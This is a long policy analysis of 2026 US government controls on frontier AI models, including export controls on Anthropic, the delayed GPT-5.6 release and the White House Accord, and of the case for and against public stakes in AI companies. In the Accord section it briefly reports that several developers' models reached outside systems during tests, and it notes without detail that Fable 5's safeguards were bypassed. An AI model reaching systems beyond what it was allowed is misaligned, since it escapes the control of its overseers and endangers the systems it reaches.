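In the order's first weeks, commentators disagreed mainly over whether it was too weak. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* cited it as proof that the administration had little appetite for regulation, and Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, regretted that it was not mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that developers could decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the dangers, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about every leading model would attract hackers.

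### The export-control letter

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that blocked dangerous requests. A US company, which press reports identified as Amazon Web Services, had warned officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem minor and common to other models.

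The law firm Mayer Brown describes two legal grounds for control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The order's weak point was the meaning of "export." A customer who uses Claude over the internet sends and receives text, while the model stays on computers that the developer controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The department had also never cited concern about Chinese and Russian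 intelligence as grounds for requiring a license for every foreigner in the world. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

On June 26, the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls four days later, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks," as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, it passed some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model.

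The order therefore got the government a safer product in less than three weeks, which few legislatures could have done. But Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or a remedy under their contracts. Some may have been using the models to defend their own networks. These customers now have a reason to keep a downloadable model in reserve, and many of the best are Chinese. Repeated use of the power could therefore weaken the lead it is supposed to protect.

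### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but instead gave the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited release. OpenAI cited no legal duty to comply and said it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default," according to RANE.

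On July 8, the administration cleared a broad launch. Ordinary customers had waited twelve days, so security had again briefly taken priority over public access. The delay took the government far less effort than the order to Anthropic. OpenAI was also discussing its offer of a 5 percent stake at the time, which gave it another reason to cooperate.

### The White House Accord

By September, officials were also worried because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

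The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and keep them from breaking into other systems (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). An internal team and then an outside auditor would check those controls, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. No law requires any of this. Trump called the Accord "morally binding," and the signatories accepted only that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

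The terms of the Accord that Mascellino and Basu describe concern safety controls. They would not share AI's gains, because they include no payment to citizens, public shareholding or promise of affordable access. They also do not give the military priority or let officials veto releases, so the Accord did little for the strategic goal either, except where safer models are also harder to misuse.

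### Is this an unlegislated licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argued in August that the administration now functions as a licensing authority. It decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, although Congress never explicitly gave it that power. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner wrote that outsiders could not tell which models the government's framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with foreign governments, because the framework had still not been released. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, had complained in June of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," PYMNTS reported.

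Supporters of the controls can reply that Congress did legislate, by giving the Commerce Department broad power over emerging technologies because nobody can list them in advance. They can add that officials who learn of a serious flaw in a public model can't wait for hearings. Conner partly agrees, since he thinks the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

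The reply works better for the letter to Anthropic than for GPT-5.6, where the government cited no statute. It also doesn't justify keeping the whole framework secret. The NSA has good reason to hide its test questions, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models to pass, but it could still publish who makes the decision, how long a review may last and how a company can appeal. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a rule for all developers. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, which would still let officials act within days.

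### Can security claims hide favoritism?

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that an administration could extract concessions from any developer that needed its approval to sell a product. In one of Conner's two hypothetical examples, a president secretly names his own party a trusted partner before an election and excludes the other. In the second, he holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested.

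Suspicion about the government's motives in 2026 centered on its treatment of Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department issued its order. Just Security found no clear explanation for why the order covered only Anthropic's models. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not very worried about the model and were mostly continuing their feud with the company.

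There is also evidence against this. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public because of its hacking abilities, and Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave the department a factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from a shutdown of the models. Two weeks later, the government also restricted OpenAI, even though it was on much better terms with that company.

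The government sent Anthropic a binding order that shut down products already in use, while it sent OpenAI a request and let it keep serving selected partners. Timing may explain some of the difference, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was already public and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was not. Government hostility toward Anthropic could also explain it. The government never published its evidence about the flaw in Fable 5, so outsiders could not check whether a friendlier company with the same flaw would have received the same order.

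## The case for serving both goals through public ownership, and the case against government involvement

Some people reject the choice between sharing AI's gains and controlling AI for national security. Supporters of "public AI" think a government with its own computers, models and experts could defend the country better and spread AI's benefits more widely. Free-market groups think the government should neither own stakes in AI developers nor direct them, because either would slow American companies and reward those with political connections.

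### The argument for public AI

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, has made a detailed case for public AI. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, were answering an argument that had become common by 2024: the United States needs its leading AI companies to beat China, so the government should not burden them with regulation or antitrust suits. They agreed that the country needs to lead in AI, but thought it dangerous to rely on a few private "national champions." Their case rests on five claims:

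1. Companies work for their shareholders, whose interests can differ from the country's. Most of the big technology companies operate in China, depend on it for hardware, or have tried to enter its market.
2. A government that buys all its AI from a few companies has little bargaining power, and a single executive can frustrate its policy.
3. Dominant companies innovate less when neither competitors nor regulators restrain them.
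4. A government with its own data centers, models and staff could do sensitive work itself, judge contractors' offers better, and stop buying when the offers were poor.
5. The same staff and machines could work on problems that earn companies little, such as food insecurity or the delivery of veterans' benefits.

They would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities. One rule would separate the layers of the industry, much as American law once barred railroads from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried. A cloud company, for example, might be barred from developing models that compete with its customers' models. Another rule would make chipmakers, cloud companies and developers serve all customers on equal terms. A third would limit foreign ownership.

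The second claim looks stronger now than it did in 2024. Sitaraman and Pascal warned that a contractor might withhold a critical product over a policy disagreement, and cited Elon Musk's refusal to provide satellite service for a Ukrainian attack. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024), a supercomputing specialist in the AI industry, asked when a major technology company had ever done this to the US government, and could not picture a successful one doing it. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use came fairly close to a company doing this.

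Buying from several suppliers is a cheaper way than public ownership to reduce the government's dependence on any one of them. In that dispute, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI almost at once. Having several suppliers helps less, though, if they all refuse the same thing.

The third claim is weaker, at least for companies that develop models. Lockwood called AI one of the most fiercely competitive races in the history of private industry, and asked which layer of the industry is supposed to be an oligopoly. Sitaraman and Pascal have a stronger case for chips and cloud computing, where they count one maker of AI processors and three big cloud companies.

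Sitaraman and Pascal hoped to hire "more affordable mission-driven staff." Lockwood's main objection was that no such people exist in AI, where the leading companies pay far more than the government does. He also pointed out that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have worked with contractors for decades to build national supercomputers.

Sitaraman and Pascal anticipated doubts about whether the government could do this, and cited the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the program that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. But private companies did much of the work on those projects. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, and drug companies developed the vaccines. These examples are good evidence that a government can direct and pay for a huge technical effort, but weaker evidence that it can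 do so without private companies.

### Four kinds of public AI

A government can claim to have public AI while owning very little of it. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) compared programs around the world and found four approaches, which many countries combine.

| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or borrowing from companies | US research pilot (NAIRR) | Quick to start | Continued dependence on the companies |
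| Funding universities and nonprofits | Empire AI in New York | Trains researchers and supports unprofitable work | Hard to match industry's scale |
| State investment in companies | China, United Arab Emirates | Officials can steer development | Hard to tell public benefit from private gain |
| Government-run systems | Japan's ABCI computing service | Broad access and more competition | Needs steady spending and skilled staff |

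They expect the first and third approaches to deepen inequality, because private owners collect the returns. The American pilot gives researchers computing time and models, but companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic donate most of these resources. India's program offers more than 18,000 processors at a discount, but the companies that supply the processors still own them.

A public shareholding like the one in the Sanders bill would not create public AI in the Vanderbilt sense either. The government could own half of a developer, and receive income and votes from its shares, but still have no engineers of its own who could run the models. If the company's staff quit over a military contract, the army would be no better off than any other customer.

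### Who decides when the military and civilians need the same system

Public ownership does not settle whether civilian or military users get computing power first. If a war began while a public data center was helping a university search for new antibiotics, the military might want every processor to defend its networks, and somebody would have to choose. Sitaraman and Pascal want public AI to serve both kinds of user but give no rule for which comes first. Their equal-terms rule would make the choice harder at private companies, because a cloud provider that had to treat all customers alike could not put the army first unless the law made an exception.

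They also propose that public employees in a classified facility be the first to handle any dangerously capable system. That may well be safer than leaving it to a company rushing to release a product, but it would also keep civilian researchers out for as long as the system stayed classified.

Something like this happened to Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In the year after it opened in April 2024, researchers used it to study new materials, disease treatment and the power grid, according to ExecutiveGov. Early in 2025 it moved to a classified network, where its work includes plutonium aging and biological threats. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) quotes an associate director as saying that the laboratory had always planned the move, but that it "happened quickly"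 because of the pace of AI. Since the civilian use was always meant to be temporary, this is not a clear case of conflict between the two goals. The civilian research did lose the machine, however, and the laboratory's account mentions no replacement.

Venado also shows how hard it is for public AI to avoid depending on private companies. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on Nvidia chips by August 2025. OpenAI would struggle to switch off a model on someone else's classified network, so the laboratory is less likely than an ordinary customer to be cut off, but it still needs OpenAI or another developer whenever it wants a better model.

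GPS is a more encouraging example, because Congress wrote both purposes into law. The *United States Code*, as published on GovInfo, puts the Secretary of Defense in charge of the satellites and requires him to provide civilian service continuously, worldwide and without user fees. He must also find ways to stop an enemy from using GPS in one area without hindering peaceful use elsewhere. The law gives the military priority over civilian regulators by forbidding him to agree to any regulatory restriction proposed by another department that would harm the system's military potential.

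GPS avoids the hardest problem in public AI, though, because any number of phones can receive the same satellite signal. A processor being used to defend a military network cannot be used to search for antibiotics at the same time, so a law for public AI would have to divide a limited supply of computing power between such uses.

The European Union has begun to write such rules. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU help fund "AI gigafactories," very large computing centers that private partners help build and run. The EU receives computing time in proportion to its funding. Public bodies can use this time for free, and so can small firms for their own innovation projects. EU-funded research gets reserved capacity with priority in scheduling. A governing board may also write special rules for strategic and security projects. The board can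 set the conditions of access only with the EU's vote and the votes of at least 55 percent of participating member states, which must contain at least 65 percent of the population.

This gives the decision to a mostly civilian body and gives researchers a promise they can cite. The regulation does not settle whether a security project can take over the capacity reserved for research. The voting rule also works better for planning than for emergencies, so the board would have to agree on this question before a crisis.

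Public ownership leaves the conflict in place but makes different people responsible for settling it. Sitaraman and Pascal are probably right that Congress and the courts can watch a public agency more closely than they can watch a company's board, but their argument is weaker if the important decisions are classified. The cleanest solution would be to build enough spare capacity for both users, but leaving it idle in peacetime would be very expensive.

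### The argument against stakes and control

Proposals for public ownership met quick resistance in June 2026. The columnist Ezra Klein had suggested that the government develop a model to compete with private ones, and the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) objected that people were right to doubt the government's abilities. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) opposed public stakes.

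The think tank R Street argues more broadly against both government stakes in AI companies and government control of them. It predicts that if the government owns or directs AI companies, officials will start choosing which firms and technical methods deserve support. Companies would then put more effort into pleasing officials and less into improving their products. R Street quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the agency that regulated airline routes and fares, and concluded that it was best to abolish it.

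This is a serious problem for the Vanderbilt plan, which depends on a regulator strong enough to control chipmakers and cloud companies. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T's Bell Labs produced some of the most important inventions of the twentieth century while regulators controlled the company's prices. Both sides also cite the internet as support, but they describe different stages of its development. Sitaraman and Pascal credit the government that paid for it, and R Street credits the entrepreneurs who were free to build on it.

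*An End to AI Competition?*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, focuses on the Sanders bill. It notes that the bill's protection from lawsuits would also cover private directors who supported the fund's goals. Private directors might also go along with the fund's representatives for fear of government retribution. A supplier seeking work from an AI company might worry less about having the best product and more about its relationship with the White House.

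The American Action Forum also objects to common ownership, in which one investor owns shares in competing companies. It mistakenly calls the practice generally illegal. The law it cites, Section 8 of the Clayton Act, bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competitors. Large index funds routinely own shares in competing companies.

The economic worry is sound even though the legal claim is wrong. Suppose one developer cuts its prices, earns $1 billion more from new customers, and costs its competitors $1.5 billion. Its ordinary shareholders benefit. A fund that owned half of every developer would gain $500 million and lose $750 million, so it would prefer that nobody cut prices. The bill forbids the fund's managers to coordinate competition between companies, but they could still vote against aggressive plans at each company separately. Customers would pay more,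 and American developers might improve their models more slowly. People who fear a reckless AI race would count the slower pace as a benefit.

Public ownership could also lead American companies to lose foreign customers. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) points out that many buyers want a service that a foreign government cannot cut off, and argues that public ownership would give them more reason to choose a supplier in their own country. The June order to Anthropic gave buyers the same reason without public ownership, so this objection applies at least as much to government control.

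R Street's last argument is that a government with influence over AI companies could press them to change what their models tell people about politics. As evidence that officials would be tempted to do this, R Street cites threats by the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to revoke broadcasters' licenses because of their coverage. However, those broadcasters are privately owned and the threats relied on licensing power, so a government can apply this kind of pressure without owning shares in a company.

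R Street would still give the government a role, but it prefers broad-based taxes to public shareholdings and general rules to special arrangements with particular companies. This approach would allow some sharing of AI's gains, and even a published safety rule for all developers. But it offers little guidance for a case like the one in June, when officials believed that a model already on sale had a dangerous flaw. Someone would have to judge whether the model broke the general rule, and that decision would again raise suspicions of favoritism.

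### Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and Renault

After OpenAI's 5 percent offer became public, R Street published an article using three European cases to argue that even a minority government stake leads to stagnation and political interference. The article contains some careless errors. It calls Airbus's parent company, the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), the "Eastern Air Defense Sector," which is an American military unit. It also uses "golden share" for ordinary minority stakes. The cases are still useful because they show what governments wanted from their shares.

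Germany began selling Deutsche Telekom, its state telephone company, to investors in 1996 and still holds more than a quarter of the shares. R Street argues that government backing let the company protect its old copper network and lobby against competition, which left Germany behind in broadband. Good evidence supports the claim about lobbying. In 2007, Germany changed its telecommunications law to shield "new markets" from regulation, which would have helped Deutsche Telekom keep competitors off its new high-speed network. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the change broke EU law.

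But partial state ownership can't explain the whole delay. R Street contrasts Germany with the competitive markets of Scandinavia, where the Norwegian state owns most of Telenor and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia. The city of Stockholm owns a company that built a fiber network and rents it to competing providers. France also moved ahead of Germany in fiber while its government held a large stake in Orange, the former monopoly.

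The trouble in Germany seems to have arisen because the government owned shares in one competitor and wrote the rules for all of them. Weak competition made the government's shares more valuable but gave customers slower or more expensive service. In the terms used for AI, the conflict was between the public's income and its access, and it had little to do with national security.

European governments began backing Airbus in 1970 for a strategic reason: they did not want to depend on American aircraft makers. R Street concentrates on 2006, when the A380, a giant passenger jet, fell about two years behind schedule. R Street puts the initial loss at $7 billion and blames the political structure that the governments had imposed.

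The immediate cause was that many electrical cables did not fit, because engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used different versions of the same design software. Politics contributed, because the company had divided the work between countries partly to satisfy their governments. The French president and the German chancellor then negotiated over where to cut jobs, and the company's chief executive called political interference "a poison." The plan announced in 2007 cut about 4,300 jobs in France and 3,700 in Germany.

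The German federal government owned no shares in EADS when the crisis began, and the carmaker DaimlerChrysler held the main German stake. The government still had influence because Airbus employed thousands of people in Germany and relied on government loans and military orders. Giving up shares would therefore not have kept the chancellor out of the argument.

R Street concedes that Airbus built competitive aircraft and challenged Boeing, but it understates Airbus's success. Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time in 2003. In 2024 it delivered 766 to Boeing's 348, although Boeing's safety and production problems explain part of the gap. The governments set out to create a European competitor, and they succeeded. Taxpayers helped pay for it, and the World Trade Organization found that some of the loans to Airbus were illegal subsidies. It also ruled against American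 subsidies to Boeing.

Supporters of public AI and R Street draw opposite lessons from Airbus. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* takes the company as a model and argues that AI can serve every country's economic and security interests only if it combines public value with a credible business plan. However, Airbus took 33 years to overtake Boeing. An aircraft design can sell for decades, while an AI model may be out of date within a year, which supports R Street's argument that delay would do more damage in AI.

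The French state owned 15 percent of Renault in 2015. A 2014 law had given double votes to shareholders who kept their shares for at least two years, unless a company's shareholders voted to keep one vote per share. Renault's board proposed this. The economy minister, Emmanuel Macron, spent about $1.3 billion to raise the state's holding to almost 20 percent, and the board's proposal won a majority but not the two-thirds it needed. R Street describes the result as "direct, limitless political control."

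The state had only enough votes to block a change, not to run the company, and any long-term shareholder could get double votes. Later in 2015, the government accepted a cap on its votes for most decisions, and in 2017 it sold the extra shares. But the episode does support R Street's narrower point that a government can quickly turn a modest stake into a decisive one when the law favors it. This matters for OpenAI's offer because the 5 percent stake could grow.

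According to R Street, the French government wanted to protect jobs, industrial control and Renault's position in its partnership with Nissan. The Airbus dispute also centered on jobs. In both cases, politicians used ownership of a nationally important company to distribute benefits, but only to a narrow group. Workers in particular towns benefited, while other taxpayers and shareholders bore much of the cost.

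AI developers employ far fewer people than Airbus or Renault, so a government shareholder would have fewer factory jobs to defend. It might instead favor regions that want data centers, or press a developer to delay a product that would take the jobs of a large group of voters. Either choice could help some people while lowering the fund's income for everyone else, and a delay could also reduce the country's lead in AI.

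## Where the two goals conflict and where they agree

Some conflicts between sharing AI's gains and controlling AI for national security come from the policy tool a government chooses, and it can avoid those by choosing another. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, think this is true of public shareholdings. (This Sanders is the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They want the public to have both money and influence, but think part-ownership would give the government a reason to act on behalf of the companies. They would instead raise the money through taxes and get the influence by building public models. Other conflicts would remain even with different tools, because a sale that the government blocks produces no income to share or tax.

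The table compares the three parts of the distributive goal with the four parts of the strategic goal.

| | Speed | Priority use | Secrecy | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Mostly agree: faster growth raises the value of public shares | Mostly agree if the state pays the market price | Mostly agree: theft also hurts shareholders | Conflict: blocked sales lower income |
| Access | Mixed: users bring in revenue but take up computing power | Conflict when computing power is short | Conflict over downloadable models | Conflict when a developer can't separate foreign users from others |
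| Votes | Depends on what the public owners want | Conflict if they refuse military work | Conflict: owners can't judge what is classified | Small: owners can't vote away a license requirement |

### Money

Developing AI faster usually also makes more money. A developer that reaches a new capability first can charge more for it, so its shares rise and a public fund that owns some of them gains. Sanders and Schneier see a danger in this, because the government would have a reason to remove regulations and push people to use AI even where it worked badly.

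The two goals align less if the public wants cash soon. Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026). A company losing that much can pay a dividend only by cutting spending or raising more money from investors.

Priority use costs a public fund little as long as the military pays what other customers would. Secrecy also protects the fund, because a foreign competitor with stolen weights could take the developer's customers.

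Denying AI technology to rivals is the part of the strategic goal that most clearly costs the public money. Sanders and Schneier give the example of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. If its value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake would double too. They therefore expect the fund's managers to support chip sales "foreign and domestic" as eagerly as private investors do. Washington has already taken a share of the revenue from some chip exports, which gives it a similar financial interest in foreign sales.

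They cite Norway as a warning, arguing that its wealth fund's oil shares have made the state dependent on oil companies and slowed its action on climate change. But the fund invests only abroad and may hold no more than 10 percent of the votes in a listed company. A ministry, not the fund, holds the state's two-thirds stake in Equinor, the country's main oil company. Norway also taxes oil profits at 78 percent, so it would depend heavily on oil even if it owned no shares.

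### Access

Giving Americans access to AI conflicts with denying it to foreigners because a developer usually knows a customer's payment details and network address, but not their citizenship, so the June order to Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners. The conflict is smaller if the developer can remove a dangerous ability instead of excluding people. Fable 5 returned in July with extra limits on cybersecurity questions, and everyone could use it for other work.

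Releasing a downloadable model makes it harder to keep the technology secret and away from adversaries, because the developer publishes the weights and cannot recall them. A chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers exposes much less. Public access conflicts with priority use by the government only when computing power runs short.

### Votes

A shareholder who votes on a classified project has to know what the project involves. Suppose a developer's board must decide whether to delay a product because an intelligence agency wants to use the model's hacking abilities first. The directors could get security clearances, as directors of defense contractors do, and vote on the public's behalf. But they could not explain their votes, so citizens could not tell whether the directors had served them well.

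The Sanders bill does not deal with this problem. According to the U.S. Senate text, the commission that manages the fund must publish its shareholder votes at least every quarter, including what each vote was about. This clause makes no exception for secrets. The damage would probably be limited, because boards approve most contracts without asking shareholders.

The bill requires a yearly report covering only the actions of commissioners who sit on company boards, and the report may leave out anything the law forbids the commission to disclose. But another clause bars commissioners from sitting on those boards. Read literally, the bill requires a report that covers nobody, so the public would not learn from it what its directors had done.

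How votes affect the speed of AI development and the government's priority use of AI depends on who casts them. Senator Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but a commission with different members could use the same votes to speed it up. The members could also refuse military work or welcome it.

### What a blocked release would cost

*The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter scenarica, makes the fullest case that public ownership would weaken security controls. In its example, the government holds back a model for six months and the developer's value falls by 10 percent as a result. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, shareholders would lose $85.2 billion. A public stake of 5 percent would lose about $4.3 billion, roughly twice scenarica's own estimate, and a stake of 50 percent would lose $42.6 billion. An official who wanted to block the release would have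 to defend that loss.

However, the government would lose money even if it owned no shares, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, describes an argument by the economist Dean Baker that this tax already makes the government a kind of partner. The government takes a share of a company's profits and lets the company subtract losses from later taxable profits.

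A company's share value depends on its profits after tax. If shareholders lose $85.2 billion in this way, and all of the lost profit would have been taxable in the United States, the company has lost about $107.8 billion before tax. The Treasury would have collected 21 percent of that, or about $22.6 billion.

| Public stake | Lost tax | Loss on shares | Total public loss | Share of the lost pre-tax profit |
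|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $22.6 billion | $0 | $22.6 billion | 21% |
| 5 percent | $22.6 billion | $4.3 billion | $26.9 billion | 25% |
| 50 percent | $22.6 billion | $42.6 billion | $65.2 billion | 60% |

A 5 percent stake would therefore add less than a fifth to a loss the government already faces. The tax figure is an upper limit, since AI developers earn some of their profits abroad and can use past losses to reduce their taxes. But even if only a quarter of the lost profit were taxable in the United States, the Treasury would still lose about $4.7 billion in taxes, slightly more than on the shares.

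Anti-tax groups make a similar comparison to argue that the public already has a large enough share. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *Tech Companies Feel the Bern* lists a 21 percent federal tax on profits, a state tax of about 5 percent and a 23.8 percent tax on dividends and capital gains. It concludes that government already owns nearly half of successful companies. That figure is too high, because shareholders pay tax only on the profits left after the company has paid its own taxes. Together the three taxes take at most about 44 percent, and less when the shareholder is a pension fund or a charity.

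The tax comparison also weakens the case for avoiding the conflict by taxing AI companies instead of owning them. When the government blocks sales, it collects less from a tax on profits. It also collects less from a tax on tokens, because a model that nobody may use produces none. Revenue from a tax on data centers' energy use, which Sanders and Schneier also mention, would fall less if the developer could use the same computers for something else.

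### What a stake adds to a tax

If the government already stands to lose more in tax revenue than it would on a 5 percent stake, critics of the stake have to explain why owning it would change anyone's behavior. One reason is that a loss on shares is visible. A listed company's share price falls within minutes of bad news, and a journalist can calculate the public's loss by multiplying the fall by the number of shares it holds. Lost tax revenue is spread over many years, and nobody can say exactly how much was lost.

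A public fund also has named beneficiaries. Tax revenue goes into the general budget, so citizens can't tell which payments would have been larger if OpenAI had earned more. The Sanders bill would instead link payments to share prices by letting Congress spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average month-end value over the year.

This link would matter much more for rules that affect the whole industry than for a single blocked release. If the 10 percent fall at OpenAI lasted all year, the maximum Congress could pay out would drop by about $2.1 billion, or $6 per American. If a strict new rule instead reduced the whole $7 trillion fund by 10 percent, the maximum would drop by $35 billion, or about $102 per person. Voters are unlikely to protest over losing $6 but might protest over losing $102, especially if the government had promised them $1,000.

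Shares can also give their owners votes and information. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose work inspired the Sanders bill, argue in *Sharing the Algorithm* that owners can learn about a company's plans directly and influence them early, while regulators usually react later.

Some proposals would give the government a share of company profits without voting rights. Baker (2017), in *Instead of Taxes, Make Corporations Give the Government Stock*, suggested replacing the corporate tax with non-voting shares, perhaps 25 percent of each company. A company could then withhold profits from the government only by withholding them from its other shareholders too. The Washington Post's *How Trump’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Could Solve a Tax Problem* (2025) proposed giving such shares to the fund that President Trump had ordered officials to plan. Non-voting shares would avoid the conflict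 between votes and secrecy, but the public would still lose money if the government blocked a sale.

The blocked-release calculation leaves out the harm that the restriction might prevent. If releasing the model carried a one-in-five chance of a disaster that halved the developer's value, the expected loss would also be 10 percent, and shareholders would gain nothing by opposing the delay. But most of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on other people, and private shareholders have little financial reason to consider it. Citizens who owned the shares would have more reason to consider it, because they would also depend on the hospitals and banks that the attackers might hit.

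Some of that harm would directly reduce the value of a fund with broad investments. Suppose the fund held $42.6 billion of OpenAI shares and $400 billion of shares in other American companies. An attack that cut the value of those other shares by about 1 percent would cost it as much as the 10 percent fall in OpenAI's shares. OpenAI's April proposal for a diversified fund would therefore create less pressure against security controls than its later offer of a fund that would at first hold only AI companies.

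### The government as shareholder and regulator

The most common objection to public stakes is that the government would be regulating companies it partly owned. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* quotes Nat Purser of the digital-rights group Public Knowledge, who warned of "substantial conflicts of interest." Huddleston and DeHaven warn that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the value of the government's shares, and that a procurement office might favor the company the government partly owned. They add that a president might put political pressure on the company and justify it as protecting the public's investment.

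They also ask how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have gone if the government had been a large shareholder as well as a customer. If the administration had controlled half the votes, it could have pressed the board to drop the company's limits on military use, without labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under the Sanders bill, a commission whose goals include public safety would hold the votes, and it might have defended the limits.

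Under the bill, financial solvency is only one of this commission's five goals, and its directors may act against a company's financial interests. The bill therefore does not support Scenarica's view that the commission would still resist safety restrictions because a fund manager's duty is to seek returns. That argument is more convincing for an ordinary investment fund, whose managers would normally have a duty to maximize returns.

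Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the danger comes mainly from voluntary deals. They prefer a law that takes the same proportion of every large developer's shares. An independent commission, bound by conflict-of-interest rules, would manage the shares.

This is a good answer to the fear of bribery, but a weaker one to the fear that the government will protect its own investment. A 50 percent stake gives the government ten times as much to lose from a falling share price as a 5 percent stake, whether it got the shares through a law or a private deal. A better answer is that the commission would own the shares while the Commerce Department decided on export controls, so the officials deciding on controls would not have to answer for the fund's returns. But the president would still appoint people to both bodies and take the blame if payments fell.

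Ownership could also make the government stricter. In *When the State Joins the Cap Table*, Iqbal (2026) asks whether agencies would go easy on OpenAI because taxpayers owned part of it, or be harder on it because the public expected more of it. Avi-Yonah expects voters to blame the government if a company it partly owns causes serious harm. He thinks this could put politicians off investing at all. It could also push them to block a doubtful release, since a president could not easily blame private executives for a disaster at a company half owned by the government.

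In 2026, the government limited Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales even though it stood to collect taxes from both in the future, which suggests that a financial interest alone is a weak restraint. It owned no shares in either company, however, so these decisions don't show whether owning shares would restrain it more.

### Would the government hold back its company's rivals?

A public stake in one company tempts the government to favor that company, unlike a general tax. Suppose the public owns 5 percent of one developer and none of its main competitor. If the government blocks the competitor's new model, customers switch, and $20 billion of market value moves from the competitor to the first developer, the public's shares gain $1 billion. Corporate tax revenue would stay about the same, because the Treasury would collect more from one company and less from the other.

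*AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) makes this point about market share and warns that competitors would doubt the government's decisions even when officials acted fairly. Bloomberg founder Michael Bloomberg (2026) argues that partial government ownership would make it even easier for the largest companies to keep out startups. Officials could also present such favoritism as a security measure. As scenarica points out, they could call a publicly owned developer a national champion against cheap Chinese models and then protect it from American competitors too.

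The US government has been accused before of using regulation to help a company it partly owned. In early 2010, it owned about 61 percent of General Motors while its road-safety agency was investigating Toyota over cars that sped up unexpectedly. The agency fined Toyota $16.4 million, the largest penalty the law then allowed, for reporting a defect too late. Some commentators accused the government of helping its own carmaker. The case doesn't prove that it did, and the agency had good reason to act, since Toyota had recalled millions of vehicles with real problems in their pedals and floor mats. But the government's stake in General Motors made that harder to believe.

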